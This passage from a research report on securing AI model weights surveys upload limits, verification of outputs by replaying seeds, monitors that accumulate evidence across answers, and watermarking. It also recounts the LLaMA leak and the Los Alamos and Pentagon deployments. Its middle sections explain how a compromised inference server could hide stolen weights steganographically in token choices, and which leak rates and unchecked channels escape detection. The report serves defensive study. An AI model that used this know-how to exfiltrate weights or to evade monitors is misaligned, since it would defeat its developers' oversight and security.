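The transcripts show how the method fails. In one algebra problem, Haiku asked about every step of a solution that started from the wrong setup. Opus truthfully confirmed the steps, but none of the questions was about the setup. On programming tasks, Haiku often asked about side issues, such as whether to reject negative inputs, and missed the actual bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little. Some problems don't suit the method at all. For example, a small model that can't calculate the square root of 17 won't get its decimals from a few yes/no answers.

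At a compression ratio of 0.004, the least compressed result, exfiltrating a 1 TB model would take 250 days. Rinberg gives this figure only for a version that works every time and says the current one isn't ready for use. When the current version fails, the developer has to send the answer by another method, and those answers soon make up most of the traffic. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers, at a ratio of 0.004, and the other half were sent at 0.09, the average ratio would be 0.047 and exfiltration would take only 21 days.

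All these methods require the machines on both sides to get exactly the same results from the small model, because slight numerical differences between chips can make the rest of a message unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved.

### Why small files are poorly protected

Upload limits do little to protect a secret that is small compared with everyday traffic, such as an adapter. A company might run a public model on its own machines and add a private adapter trained on its own data. Anyone can download the public model, so the adapter is the part worth stealing, and it may take up only 10 to 200 MB. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues in AI safety about their use of AI tools and estimated outgoing traffic of 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day. If uploads were limited to that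 rate, a thief could still copy out an adapter in 20 minutes to seven hours, depending on its size.

The table compares the 1 TB model with a 100 MB adapter on a system that sends 1 GB a day. The figures are for a developer who lowers the limit to exactly the volume of the compressed traffic and an attacker who can use the whole limit.

| How the answers leave | Compression ratio | 1 TB model, 1 TB of text a day | 100 MB adapter, 1 GB of text a day |
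|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Word for word, general model | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Word for word, with the right adapter | 0.09 | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Rewritten briefly | 0.03 | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| Ten yes/no answers, if they always worked | 0.004 | 250 days | 25 days |

The adapter is a ten-thousandth the size of the model, but the traffic around it is only a thousandth as large, so every time in its column is a tenth of the model's. A limit strict enough to protect the adapter would be far too strict for ordinary work. Passwords and encryption keys are even smaller, so an upload limit gives them practically no protection.

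### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic introduced upload limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own policy and is separate from RAND's scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Most follow practices established elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the upload limits more unusual and experimental.

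Anthropic called these limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems. Anthropic also described the limits as a step towards air-gapping the weights, in case that becomes necessary.

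Other controls restrict who can reach the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person, so someone who takes over a single account is less likely to get the weights. Staff computers run only programs on an allowlist, which blocks simpler malicious software. Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and Claude helps staff review routine changes. About 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or related tasks, within the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated.

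The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs, hacktivists, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It is also meant to protect against employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes about ten groups with resources comparable to a state's, as well as states that target Anthropic specifically, on the grounds that the model shouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have access to those systems or can request it.

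This is a modest standard for a company that also uses upload limits. The limits help most against an intruder who has already got past the other defences, and many of the attackers most able to do that are ones Anthropic did not claim to stop.

### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic runs its models partly on machines it doesn't control. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put the company in breach of its policy, which promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many of their data centres, so the weights are presumably there too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could get physical access to the machines. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights, and an upload limit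 wouldn't stop them.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka's post that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later pointed to a change made on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard, that had excluded sophisticated insiders. His colleague Holden Karnofsky also considered the scenario out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such a theft.

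Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or its contractors at most, and thought it absurd to include the head of a rival company. Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorised access, as a US government definition seemed to do. But he said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, which excludes most of a cloud provider's staff. If those staff aren't sophisticated insiders, the standard has to protect the weights from them. Karnofsky's impression was that it did, though he wasn't confident and hadn't seen all the details of how Anthropic checked its partners.

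Habryka had the stronger argument about the policy's wording. It is hard to judge compliance with a policy when readers can't tell whether it covers thousands of people at other companies, and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer language in the next version. The claim that the weights were actually exposed is much weaker. Habryka inferred it from where customers could use Claude and from how data centres normally work, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would try to steal the weights within a year. Anthropic gave assurances but no evidence to support them.

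In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old version, each capability level came with required security measures, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The new version moves away from such hard commitments. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says it requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its plans for security and other protections, but objects that the company now decides for itself whether its safety arguments are good enough.

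A reader of Rinberg's post noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses securing "multi-terabyte model weights". If Anthropic's models are still that large, upload limits remain a sensible defence. An outsider would also need to know the upload limit and how much of it an attacker would likely get to estimate how long exfiltration would take.

### The rule in the SL5 draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for SL5, RAND's top security level, requires hardware to cap the flow of data out of each Weight Enclave, the isolated area where the weights are in use. An intruder who controls the software might be able to change a limit set in software, but not one set in hardware. The cap is supposed to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt and the other safeguards fail, so the developer has to assume that the attacker can use all the capacity it allows.

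The draft leaves each developer to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. By the formula, a cap of about 1.4 GB a day would make the theft of a 1 TB model take two years. At two bytes per token, that allows nearly 700 million tokens a day, or more than 7 billion with lossless compression to 9% of the original size. A research department could do a great deal with that. A public service that sends 1 TB of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, could not operate under such a cap.

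Thiergart and colleagues state that the rule assumes the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, they require alternative controls but don't say which. They have in mind a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which should meet this condition more easily than a company that serves the public. It could still fail to meet the condition if thousands of copies of the model wrote code and reports around the clock for use outside the enclave.

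They therefore suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. A developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one before sending them. The developer can also have the protected model write only a general plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside to carry it out. This last method reduces uploads the most, but the quality of the research then depends partly on the weaker model.

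## Checking model outputs for hidden weight data

Upload limits slow a theft, but they can't block all outgoing data because customers still need to receive answers. Someone who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in those answers. The developer therefore needs a way to tell whether the model would have written a given answer.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that observers don't notice there is a message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't conceal that it exists. For example, two people might agree that a letter beginning "Dear" means yes and one beginning "Hello" means no. The greeting then carries one bit, and a censor who reads the letter finds nothing wrong with it. Lampson's tax program, which hid data in the amount of its bill, worked the same way.

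An attacker can hide stolen weight data in a language model's outputs because several tokens often fit equally well. A compromised server can encode the data in its choice among them, and an accomplice who has signed up as a customer can collect the answers and decode them. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 could carry up to 17 bits if the output were allowed to be gibberish, but text that reads naturally carries much less.

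### Why filters leave a gap

A pattern filter searches outgoing text for suspicious content, such as passwords or long strings of random characters. It catches careless attempts to steal data, but a hidden message has no fixed pattern to search for.

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Adam Karvonen (2024) proposed testing whether the text looks like natural language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model needs an average of 3 bits to encode each token, the perplexity is 2³, or 8. A small model would calculate the perplexity of everything that leaves the inference servers, and the developer would block or flag text that scored too high.

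The filter wouldn't have to be very accurate. Karvonen calculated that even if 100 MB of flagged text were sent out every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB of weights. The developer could also run the filter after sending the outputs, so customers wouldn't have to wait for it.

Checks on model outputs can miss good steganography because it reads like natural language. Cryptographers have known since 2002 that for any practical test, some hiding method sets it off hardly more often than honest text does. But the amount of data such a method can hide depends on how unpredictable the honest text is, so it can hide very little if the developer can predict almost exactly what an honest server would send.

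### Replaying the answers

Most of the unpredictability comes from random numbers that the server draws to choose each token. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the draws. Rinberg, Karvonen and three colleagues built a checking system on this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). It has five steps:

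1. The computer that passes messages between customers and the model logs each question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores each token in the logged answer by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it with that seed.
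5. If the scores are too low, the developer responds, for example by generating the answer again, slowing down a customer's traffic or isolating the machine.

The verification server checks each token of the logged answer against the logged tokens before it. If the server generated its own answer instead, a single different word would change the rest of the text. Using the logged answer also lets the server check all positions in one pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating a short answer token by token.

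### Scoring one token

Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" a probability of 50 percent, "cloudy" 30 percent and "rainy" 15 percent as the next word. One common sampling method divides a line from 0 to 1 among the possible words in proportion to their probabilities. "Sunny" covers 0 to 0.50, "cloudy" 0.50 to 0.80 and "rainy" 0.80 to 0.95. The server uses a seed to generate a random number between 0 and 1, then sends the word whose segment contains that number. If the number is 0.62, the server sends "cloudy".

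A perplexity filter would accept "rainy" because it is a natural word here. The verification server has the number, 0.62, so it can determine that an honest server would almost certainly not have sent "rainy".

The score has to allow for small calculation errors, so it places a narrow bell curve over the number drawn and measures how much of the curve falls on each word. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.01, chosen for illustration.

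| Number drawn | Score for "sunny" | Score for "cloudy" | Score for "rainy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.497 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Almost 0 |

In the first case, only "cloudy" passes, so the attacker can't send any information. In the second, the number is so close to a boundary that an honest server might send either "sunny" or "cloudy". The attacker can send one bit by choosing between them.

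Rinberg and colleagues ran their tests with another sampling method, which adds a random amount to the model's rating of each token and picks the highest total. With this method, an attacker can hide data in the choice between the top two tokens when they are nearly tied.

### Why honest servers disagree

Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a computer rounds to whole numbers, 1,000 + 0.4 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the total is 1,001. Real chips round far more finely, but a model performs billions of these operations.

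The order depends on the chip and on how many customers' requests the server processes together, which changes with traffic. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many parts, so a tiny difference can change which parts handle the token, and that may make the difference much larger.

Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts, only one next token appeared. When they ran a Llama model with eight billion weights on their own machines, the figure was 99.8 percent. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the conditions of running a busy service.

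### How much an attacker can still send

Rinberg and colleagues describe the contest as a game. An attacker controls the inference server completely, and an accomplice outside receives its answers. The two can agree on a code beforehand, and the accomplice may know the probabilities that the model gives each token. The attacker receives a random string of bits as long as the weights. The pair wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string and the verification server has accepted every answer. The rules also limit how often the verification server may flag honest answers, so that the developer can't win by rejecting everything.

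To pass the check, an attacker must choose an answer that the server accepts. If the server accepts N tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ N bits there. A position with one acceptable token can carry no information, a position with two can carry one bit, and a position with four can carry two bits. The sum over all positions is the most that an answer can carry, whatever code the attacker uses. If that total is 10 bits short of what the secret needs, the attacker's chance of success is below 1 in 1,000.

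This result is stronger than a test against particular attacks because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. It is pessimistic, since a real accomplice probably wouldn't know the model's probabilities exactly.

### What the developer has to trust

The bound holds only if attackers can't predict or influence which answers the developer checks, because otherwise they would hide the stolen data in unchecked answers. The log must also be complete and accurate, since an attacker who can send one answer and log another will always pass the check. Attackers must not choose the seeds either, because they could encode a message in that choice without producing any suspicious tokens. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the seeds. Its description of the attackers lets the outside accomplice set the seed, but its list of assumptions rules this out.

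The verification server has to be safe from whoever took over the inference server. It holds another full copy of the weights, and the developer is trying to reduce the number of copies. But it is easier to protect than an inference server, because it can run simple code slowly and only has to send out a verdict. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it could be almost air-gapped.

An attacker could still use other routes that replaying the text would not reveal, such as signaling through the timing of answers or taking a backup.

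### Results on small models

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their best-known result is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. An attacker who avoided detection could send less than 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry in theory, or a little under 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the weights would take at least 200 times longer, so a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year.

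The comparison is with an attacker who uses all 17 bits of every token and so sends gibberish, which even a perplexity filter would catch. The compression results suggest that ordinary chatbot text holds between one and a few bits per token. Compared with an attacker who has to write natural text, replaying the answers probably makes the theft tens of times slower, not hundreds.

The 200-fold figure also assumes ordinary prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown falls to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker chooses the prompts.

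The false-positive rate was below 0.01 percent, or one honest token in 10,000. At a rate of 0.01 percent, nearly 10 percent of honest 1,000-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, so a developer could not shut down a server every time a token failed the check.

The same check can find ordinary faults, so developers have a reason to adopt it even if they don't expect theft. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, uses it to test whether a provider is running a model correctly. With the seed fixed, the provider has almost no freedom in what it sends.

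### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

The usefulness of detection depends on how fast the attacker works. The table again assumes a 1 TB model and 1 TB of outgoing text (about 500 billion tokens) a day.

| Speed | What the attacker does | Time to send 1 TB | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Replaces every answer with stolen data | 1 day | An immediate alarm and someone who can cut the connection |
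| Intermediate | Replaces 1 percent of the answers | 100 days | Random checks, followed by an investigation |
| Slow | Changes only tokens that would pass the check | At least 200 days | The delay itself |

A fast theft is easy to notice because customers get nonsense and almost every checked answer fails, but the developer has only hours to act. An almost air-gapped verification server might be too slow. If it received its logs once a week, it would report the theft several days after the thief had finished.

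Random checks are most useful at intermediate speeds. If 1 percent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If answers average 2 KB, the service sends 500 million a day. Checking one in 10,000 would mean 50,000 checks a day, and about 500 of those would be of answers containing stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one checking chip for every 200,000 inference chips would be enough. The developer would then have weeks to find the compromised machine.

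A slow theft may never set off an alarm, because the attacker stays within the differences that honest servers produce. The developer has to rely on the theft taking so long that the model is out of date by the end. If the theft would finish sooner, the developer can lower the upload limit, accept fewer differences or make the servers more consistent.

The developer could also hold back every answer until it passes the check. This would stop stolen data from leaving in an answer that failed, but customers would wait longer and the developer would have to check all traffic.

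### Adding up evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows that this gap is serious. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-authored the 2025 scheme. The team tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the worst category. In runs of 250 honest answers, it raised a false alarm at least 98 percent of the time. It also missed every run of one kind of attack, because the attacker changed many tokens but only to other likely ones, which the 2025 scheme rates as merely suspicious.

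Their replacement gives each answer a yes or no. A yes means that the answer contains a mismatch too large for rounding errors to cause often. The monitor keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers get a yes, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts.

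If q is 10 percent and λ is 2, a yes multiplies the score by 2.8 and a no multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If a compromised server gave a yes 40 percent of the time, the score would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

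Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven of these scores at once, each for a different size of mismatch, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, allowing for errors in estimating q. This assumes that the prompts, model and equipment are the same as when the developer measured the honest rate.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every run on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The table gives the results for the highest leak rate tested in that case.

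| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest answers with a difference | Leak rate (bits per token) | Runs caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Outputs from honest servers running them differ more often, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide data, though four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The 200-fold slowdown figure comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

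A thief who hides 0.03 bits per token in 500 billion tokens a day, and stays undetected, would need about 17 months to send 1 TB. That may be slow enough to protect weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 20 answers of 500 tokens, so the check, like an upload limit, does little to protect small secrets.

The monitor might do better with more data. The researchers estimated each honest rate from only 125 answers, so they had to leave a wide margin for error. A company with millions of trusted answers could use a narrower margin.

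### Heavier traffic and more consistent servers

A leak of 0.1 bits per token is tolerable only if the service sends few enough tokens. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, applied that rate to a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The total leak would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip works at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. The data centre would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, some 70 times the traffic assumed above. At that volume, even the 0.03 bits per token that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B would be enough to leak 1 TB in about eight days.

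Their paper concerns inspectors verifying what a data centre is doing, so the operator is the possible cheat there. Hidden data in model outputs was by far the largest channel that remained in their design. An operator who signalled by faking hardware failures could send only about a thousand bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues recommend making inference fully repeatable. If every honest server produced exactly the same tokens, the check could reject any difference, and a single mismatch would be good evidence of a fault or an attack. The developer would still need the logs, the seeds and the verification server.

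The main obstacle is the loss of efficiency. Gond, Kamath and colleagues write in *LLM-42* that servers could avoid most of the variation by no longer grouping requests according to traffic, but they would then produce far fewer answers. Servers could instead use software that gives the same result for any group size. An early version from the company Thinking Machines had an overhead of about 60 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since published such software for one of its large models, and Cankaya and colleagues describe its overhead as "supposedly minimal".

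### What nobody has tested

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion weights, or about 64 GB. The most capable models are far larger and run across many chips at once, and nobody has published how often their honest answers differ. The results for small models can't be used to predict that rate, because the rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

Rinberg and colleagues also used a simple form of inference that generates one token at a time. Many services speed this up by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The researchers explain how they would extend the check to this method but did not test the extension. Some versions of the method accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more choice of tokens. Longer prompts seem to be a smaller problem, since prompts of up to 12,000 tokens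 weakened the check only slightly.

None of the experiments covered AI agents that call tools. An agent sends search queries, commands and files as well as answers, and the developer would have to log and replay all of these, along with whatever the tools sent back. The experiments didn't test images or audio either. Both are much larger than text, and Karvonen expected them to be harder to filter. He suggested having small models compress and reconstruct them on the way out, which would reduce the traffic and might remove some of the hidden data.

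## Weights installed on other organisations' machines

Upload limits and replayed answers work only if the developer runs the servers. Some customers won't accept that arrangement because they would have to send the developer their data. A weapons laboratory, for example, can't type secret test results into a public chatbot. To serve these customers, the developer has to install the model on their machines, which gives each of them a full copy of the weights.

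The copy problem therefore affects both developers and customers, since whoever hands over weights or data loses technical control of them. Suppose ten hospitals want to use one model. If they use the developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights to itself but receives patient data from all ten. If each hospital installs the model, the patient data stays where it is, but ten more organisations hold the weights. Encrypted processing may let a developer lend out weights that the customer can't read, but neither of the two main cases below is known to have used it.

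| Arrangement | Who receives the user's data | Who holds the weights | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | The developer | The developer and its cloud providers | Block the user |
| Installation on a customer's isolated machines | Nobody outside the customer | The developer and the customer | Enforce the contract, if it learns of the misuse |
| Release to approved researchers | Nobody outside the research group | The developer and every approved group | Enforce the licence and refuse later requests |
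| Public release | Nobody | Anyone who downloads them | Very little |

### How LLaMA became public

In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers. To prevent misuse, Meta considered each request for access separately and licensed the weights only for non-commercial use. It wanted them to look for ways to reduce the model's bias, toxic comments and false statements.

On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the files soon spread by torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent can pass pieces of it on to others, so Meta had no central copy to take down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and Meta did not deny the leak. *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (Nellis,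 2023) reported that the company acknowledged attempts to get around its approval process but would keep giving its models to approved researchers.

Choosing recipients one by one helps less as their number grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent with a hundred recipients and more than 99 percent with five hundred.

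After a leak, the licence restrains only people who are willing to obey it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, gives the example of Stanford researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and held back the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone with worse intentions could use the leaked files.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its weights outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. But on 30 January 2025 it announced an agreement to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model from the same series. Los Alamos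 National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network, where its researchers would share it with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories.

The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, reports that OpenAI brought them in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. Researchers at first used the model for many kinds of science. Keating dates its move to the classified network to August 2025. On 28 August the laboratory said only that the move had happened earlier that year. It added that researchers would now use the Venado supercomputer for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages.

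The move cut off a number of research projects that had been using the machine. Los Alamos planned to open two more supercomputers in summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

OpenAI kept some influence over nuclear security work at Los Alamos: it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. The reviewers can assess only what the laboratory shows them. The announcements leave out who at the laboratory can open the weight files, whether the files are encrypted, and what happens to them when the agreement ends.

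Even so, this was much safer than Meta's way of handing over weights. OpenAI dealt with one site that had guards, secure rooms and eighty years of practice at keeping secrets. No theft from Venado has become public, but that is weak evidence of safety, because the weights have been there for less than a year and a half and such a laboratory would have good reason to keep a theft quiet.

### What an air gap stops

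Vox describes Los Alamos's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. The air gap encloses the whole classified network and its authorised users, not just the Venado supercomputer. Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with an ordinary chatbot.

| Event | Does the air gap stop it? |
|---|---|
| A hacker tries to reach the server over the internet | Yes |
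| The model, or malicious software beside it, tries to contact an outside address | Yes |
| The developer tries to change the model or turn it off remotely | Yes |
| An employee copies the weights to a portable drive | No |
| A courier brings in an update that somebody has tampered with | No |
| An authorised user asks the model about data the user doesn't need | No |

Portable drives undo the protection that weights get from their size. With an upload limit of 1 TB a day, a thief needs two days to send out a 2 TB model, but only 33 minutes to copy it to a portable drive that writes 1 GB a second. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their calculations by assuming that the attacker can't get to the machine with a USB drive. The developer can't assume that at a customer's site, because it depends on the customer to disable spare ports, search people at the door and make sure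 that nobody works on the server alone.

Insiders are a larger problem for the developer here than in its own data centre, because it didn't hire them and can't rescreen them every six months or watch what they do with the weights. At Los Alamos the government vets them, probably better than a company could. A bank or hospital that wanted a local copy would have no such vetting system.

Each time an isolated model needs an update, somebody has to carry in new files on a drive, which could introduce malicious code and leave with data on it. The customer can check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the files came from the developer and that nobody has altered them since. The signature does not prove that the files are harmless, because an attacker may have tampered with them before the developer signed them. Refusing updates is also risky. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI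 Immutable* points out that isolation can prevent a supplier from fixing bugs or correcting harmful behaviour.

### Who can turn the model off

Other developers have put models on classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was the first developer of leading models to do so for the US government, and the first to deploy models at the National Laboratories. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the matter soon went to court. The administration alleged that Anthropic could tamper with its models in wartime.

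*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court in March that the company lacked the access it would need to disable Claude once the military was running it. In April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology and no kill switch after deployment. It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but its account is also what one would expect for a model on a network that its developer can't reach.

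The developer can't see into the customer's machine, which reassures the customer but should worry anyone trying to limit copies. The developer can't notice someone copying the weights or check that the customer has deleted them when the contract ends. The Pentagon planned to phase Claude out of its classified networks within six months, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that replacing one model with another takes minutes, while retraining its users takes much longer. Switching users to a new model doesn't show that every backup of the old one has been deleted.

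OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which also covers classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software and updates the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI will not install models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports OpenAI's claim that this arrangement makes its restrictions easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's.

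The claim is plausible, though it comes from a company defending a controversial contract. A classifier that the developer can update is a better control than a contract clause whose breach the developer may never discover. But it makes the Pentagon rely on a supplier that can change part of the system while the military is using it, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. The two companies' accounts at least show that control over a model "deployed on a classified network" can vary widely.

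### Marking each copy

A developer that has to hand out weights can try to make leaks traceable by putting a different hidden mark, or forensic watermark, in each copy. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark that records the exact time and the data centre or server the copy came from. A developer could just as well record a customer's name.

The developer first adds some check bits to the 128, so that it can later correct a few reading errors. It then chooses weights at random from one layer of the model and spreads the bits across them by changing each weight very slightly. Brown and colleagues set the size of the change at

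change per weight = 6σ ÷ √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights (how much they typically vary) and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million weights, each one changes by 0.006σ, or 0.6 percent of the typical variation, which is too little to notice in any single weight.

To read a bit, the developer flips the signs of some of the chosen weights in a secret pattern, then adds all the chosen weights up. The flips give the million small changes the same sign, so they add up to 6,000σ. The weights' ordinary values are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, leaving around 1,000σ of noise. The mark is six times as strong as that noise, but only for someone who knows the pattern.

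A thief who trains the model further will change the weights and may damage the mark. Brown and colleagues therefore worked out which way training on a sample of ordinary text would push the layer, and designed the mark to avoid that direction. This took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the bits were wrong, and the check bits were enough to recover the whole mark.

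That is a good result for a method that takes so little effort, but the test was mild. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer, assuming others would behave similarly, and did not deliberately try to remove the mark. The training was also short. Elsewhere in the same paper, they compress a small model heavily, as a thief might before sending it, and then repair the damage by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as much training as the mark survived. The compression itself also discards the kind of fine detail that carries the mark. Two customers could also compare their copies to see which weights differed.

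To read the mark, the developer also needs the stolen weights, which it won't have if the thief keeps the file private and only uses the model's answers. The mark only identifies which copy was stolen. If investigators found Venado's mark, they would know the file came from Venado but would still have to find out who took it.

Within those limits, tracing can show a developer where and when a theft happened, which helps it fix the weakness and take the culprit to court. But tracing can't retrieve the weights or delete copies that others have downloaded. After the LLaMA leak, Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant for tracking down leakers. That claim is unconfirmed. The same article noted that the torrent was still available days later.

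### The argument over releasing weights

Supporters of wider release argue that it lets more people find a model's faults. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told VentureBeat in 2023 that security usually comes from openness, because secrecy fails as soon as somebody works out what is hidden. In a policy brief from the same year, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and colleagues argued that open weights also reduce the market power of a few companies. They thought open weights should be judged by how much risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, and had so far found little evidence of added risk.

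Heather Frase of Georgetown University objected to the comparison with open-source software. A flaw in ordinary software, she argued, mostly harms people who chose to install it. The likely victims of released model weights are people a user sets out to hurt, for example by faking their identity, and they had no say in the release. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, was not worried about the models of 2023 but expected that within two years models might matter to national security.

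Bommasani and colleagues were probably right about the models they studied, and even Anthropic's Jason Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks. But their finding doesn't carry over to more capable models. A developer can't withdraw published weights if a later study finds that they add a serious risk, but it can wait for the study before deciding whether to publish.

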